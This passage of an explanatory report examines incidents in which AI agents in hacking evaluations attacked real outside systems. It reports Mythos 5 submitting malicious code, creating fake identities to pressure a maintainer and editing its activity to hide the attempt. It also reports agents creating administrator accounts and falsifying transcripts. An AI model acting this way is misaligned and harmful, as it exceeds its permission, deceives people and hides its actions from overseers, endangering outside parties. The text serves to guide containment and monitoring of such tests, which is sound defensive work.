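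The break-in is also weak evidence of how often a customer's agent would do the same. OpenAI later repeated ExploitGym with the scaffold and instructions from its commercial products, and found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold. This is encouraging, but it's a preliminary result from the company's own test, and the reduction may not be enough at scale. If 5% of 20,000 agents would otherwise attack something, ten would still do so after a hundredfold reduction.

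### Mythos 5 and a stranger's software project

AISI's *Incident Report* explains that staff had deliberately left internet access on during the test, so the agents reached real systems without escaping from anything. The access was meant to let them download tools and work under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. Staff had also switched off the developers' filters. To compare a new range with an existing one, they ran seven models a total of 122 times. In 10 of these runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

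In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project, researched the people who maintained it, and created fake identities to press one of them to accept the code. When somebody publicly challenged the submission, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because people were careful.

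Mythos 5 went beyond the test in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35 (3%). These percentages are poor estimates of how often the models would do it again, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. In some runs, AISI had also misconfigured the instructions, so the agent wrongly believed that it could succeed only by going outside the task. But the misconfiguration can't be the whole explanation, because some agents did the same when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

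This is weaker evidence of ability than the break-in at Hugging Face, because the most serious attempts failed. It does show a model trying to deceive people as one step in a technical attack, which the range results don't measure, though Mythos 5 failed to deceive a maintainer who was paying attention. The thefts from Drift and Bybit depended on deceived employees, so a model that could deceive people well could add another important kind of step to its attack chains.

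In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in simulations to examine whether the model could be excused because it thought everything was part of the exercise. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, but on invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models. Newer models aren't necessarily safer. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

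Anthropic describes four incidents of its own, all in evaluations built by the same partner. The instructions given to Claude described a simulation without internet access, but somebody had connected it to the internet by mistake. In these tests, from July and earlier, agents reached outsiders from an environment that OpenAI thought it had closed, from others that a partner had left open by accident, and from one that AISI had opened on purpose.

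### What an authorised simulation needs

If the clinics want an agent to look for a route to their patients' records, they first need to put in writing which systems it may attack, which techniques it may use, and when it has to stop. They should also specify whether it may contact people. The clinics can give permission only for what they own, so if the backups are on another company's servers, that company has to agree too. Out-Law, citing AISI's technical account, reports that AISI's agents had internet access, but nobody had "explicitly told" them what they could not do with it.

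It is not yet clear who will be held responsible, or how, when an agent exceeds its permission. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew the source. Its chief executive later said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times (2026) article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. In December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. An ordinary company that orders a simulated attack could face similar questions from anyone whose systems the agent enters.

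Written limits alone don't hold an agent back, and they may be least effective when the clinics are well defended. If there is no route to the records, the agent has an impossible task. That is when OpenAI's agents most often looked for other ways to succeed. AISI now plans to check that its tasks can be solved by the intended route, but the clinics can't do that, because the test is meant to find out whether a route exists. They can tell the agent that "no route found" is an acceptable result, and limit how long it keeps trying. OpenAI found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to probe their surroundings and join the others.

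The agent should attack a staging copy, as in AISI's cloud test, with invented patients and with passwords that work nowhere else. If the copy contains a live key to the clinics' payroll supplier, the agent could use it to reach the supplier's real systems. The network also has to block every other route out of the test environment, including indirect ones. OpenAI concludes that cutting off direct internet access was not enough, because its agents could still reach shared services that had other connections. It is now putting separate controls around each agent's environment and around the wider network, so an agent that defeats one still faces the other.

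People should approve risky actions before the agent takes them, but they can't review every action. At ten seconds each, the 17,613 actions in the Hugging Face attack would have taken one person 49 hours to review, and anybody doing that would soon stop reading carefully. The clinics could let the agent read and scan freely within the copy, and require approval for changing permissions, deleting anything or using a newly found credential. A second model can help sort the actions. OpenAI reports that its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it re-examined, but only the network controls would have stopped the rest.

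Monitoring has to be live, and someone has to be ready to act on it. AISI's agents began their unsanctioned actions on 25 July, but its general security monitoring raised the alarm only on 28 July. Staff then ended all the runs within an hour. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. That rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, whereas in June the people on call had a real warning and decided to let the evaluation run.

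The monitoring should also use records that the agent can't change. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, by making one command look like another. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its own graders and monitors use. These findings may be about different records, but the clinics can avoid the problem by logging network traffic on a machine the agent can't access.

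A stop control is useful only if it reaches every copy of the agent. By 23 July, OpenAI had reported shutting down all work with the family of research models behind the attack. Six days later, it shut down another version it had since identified. The clinics will have far fewer agents to track, but they should still rehearse a stop before the test begins and check afterwards for accounts or programs the agent left behind. In OpenAI's own systems, responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

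AISI has made many of these changes. In August, it planned tighter network controls, monitoring that could block actions as they happen, and a rule that staff must justify internet access instead of granting it by default. In October, AISI (2026) reported extensive work on the security, isolation and monitoring of its evaluations, and set the standard that the environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. Its 1 October update said some of this work was unfinished. OpenAI is reviewing the same matters in tests that outside organisations run on its models, including how it assesses their requests for internet access or weaker safeguards.

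### Realism and containment

*Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that critics thought AISI obviously should not have given the models open internet access, especially after the attack on Hugging Face. The dates support these critics, since OpenAI disclosed its part in that attack on 21 July, four days before AISI's agents began theirs. AISI says that it judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough. Other critics argued that nobody should be surprised when a model instructed to hack goes on to hack real systems. That may excuse the model a little, but it also strengthens the case for containment.

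Containing simulated attackers in a closed network cuts them off from much of what real attackers use. The attacks on Bybit and Vercel began at suppliers, and the ticket company's trouble began on a hobby forum. The agents at Hugging Face started with publicly exposed credentials. An agent in a sealed copy of Hugging Face's systems would not have found them, and its owners might have concluded that outsiders couldn't get in.

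Testers can copy parts of the outside world into the closed environment. Before the clinics' test, for example, someone could search public leaks for staff passwords and add them, along with an imitation of the backup supplier's login page. Testers can also install tools beforehand, which would have removed one of AISI's reasons for opening the connection. But the copies contain only what someone thought to collect. A team preparing such a test for Hugging Face could easily have missed the one dataset with 14 working credentials.

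How much the clinics lose by closing the test depends on what they want to learn. They hardly need the internet to test how far an intruder could get from a receptionist's account, since nearly every link in that chain is inside their own network. To test whether someone could get in through the backup supplier, they need the supplier's consent and a connection that reaches only the systems it has agreed to expose. If the supplier refuses, the clinics can still review what the supplier's account is allowed to do on their network and start a closed test from that account.
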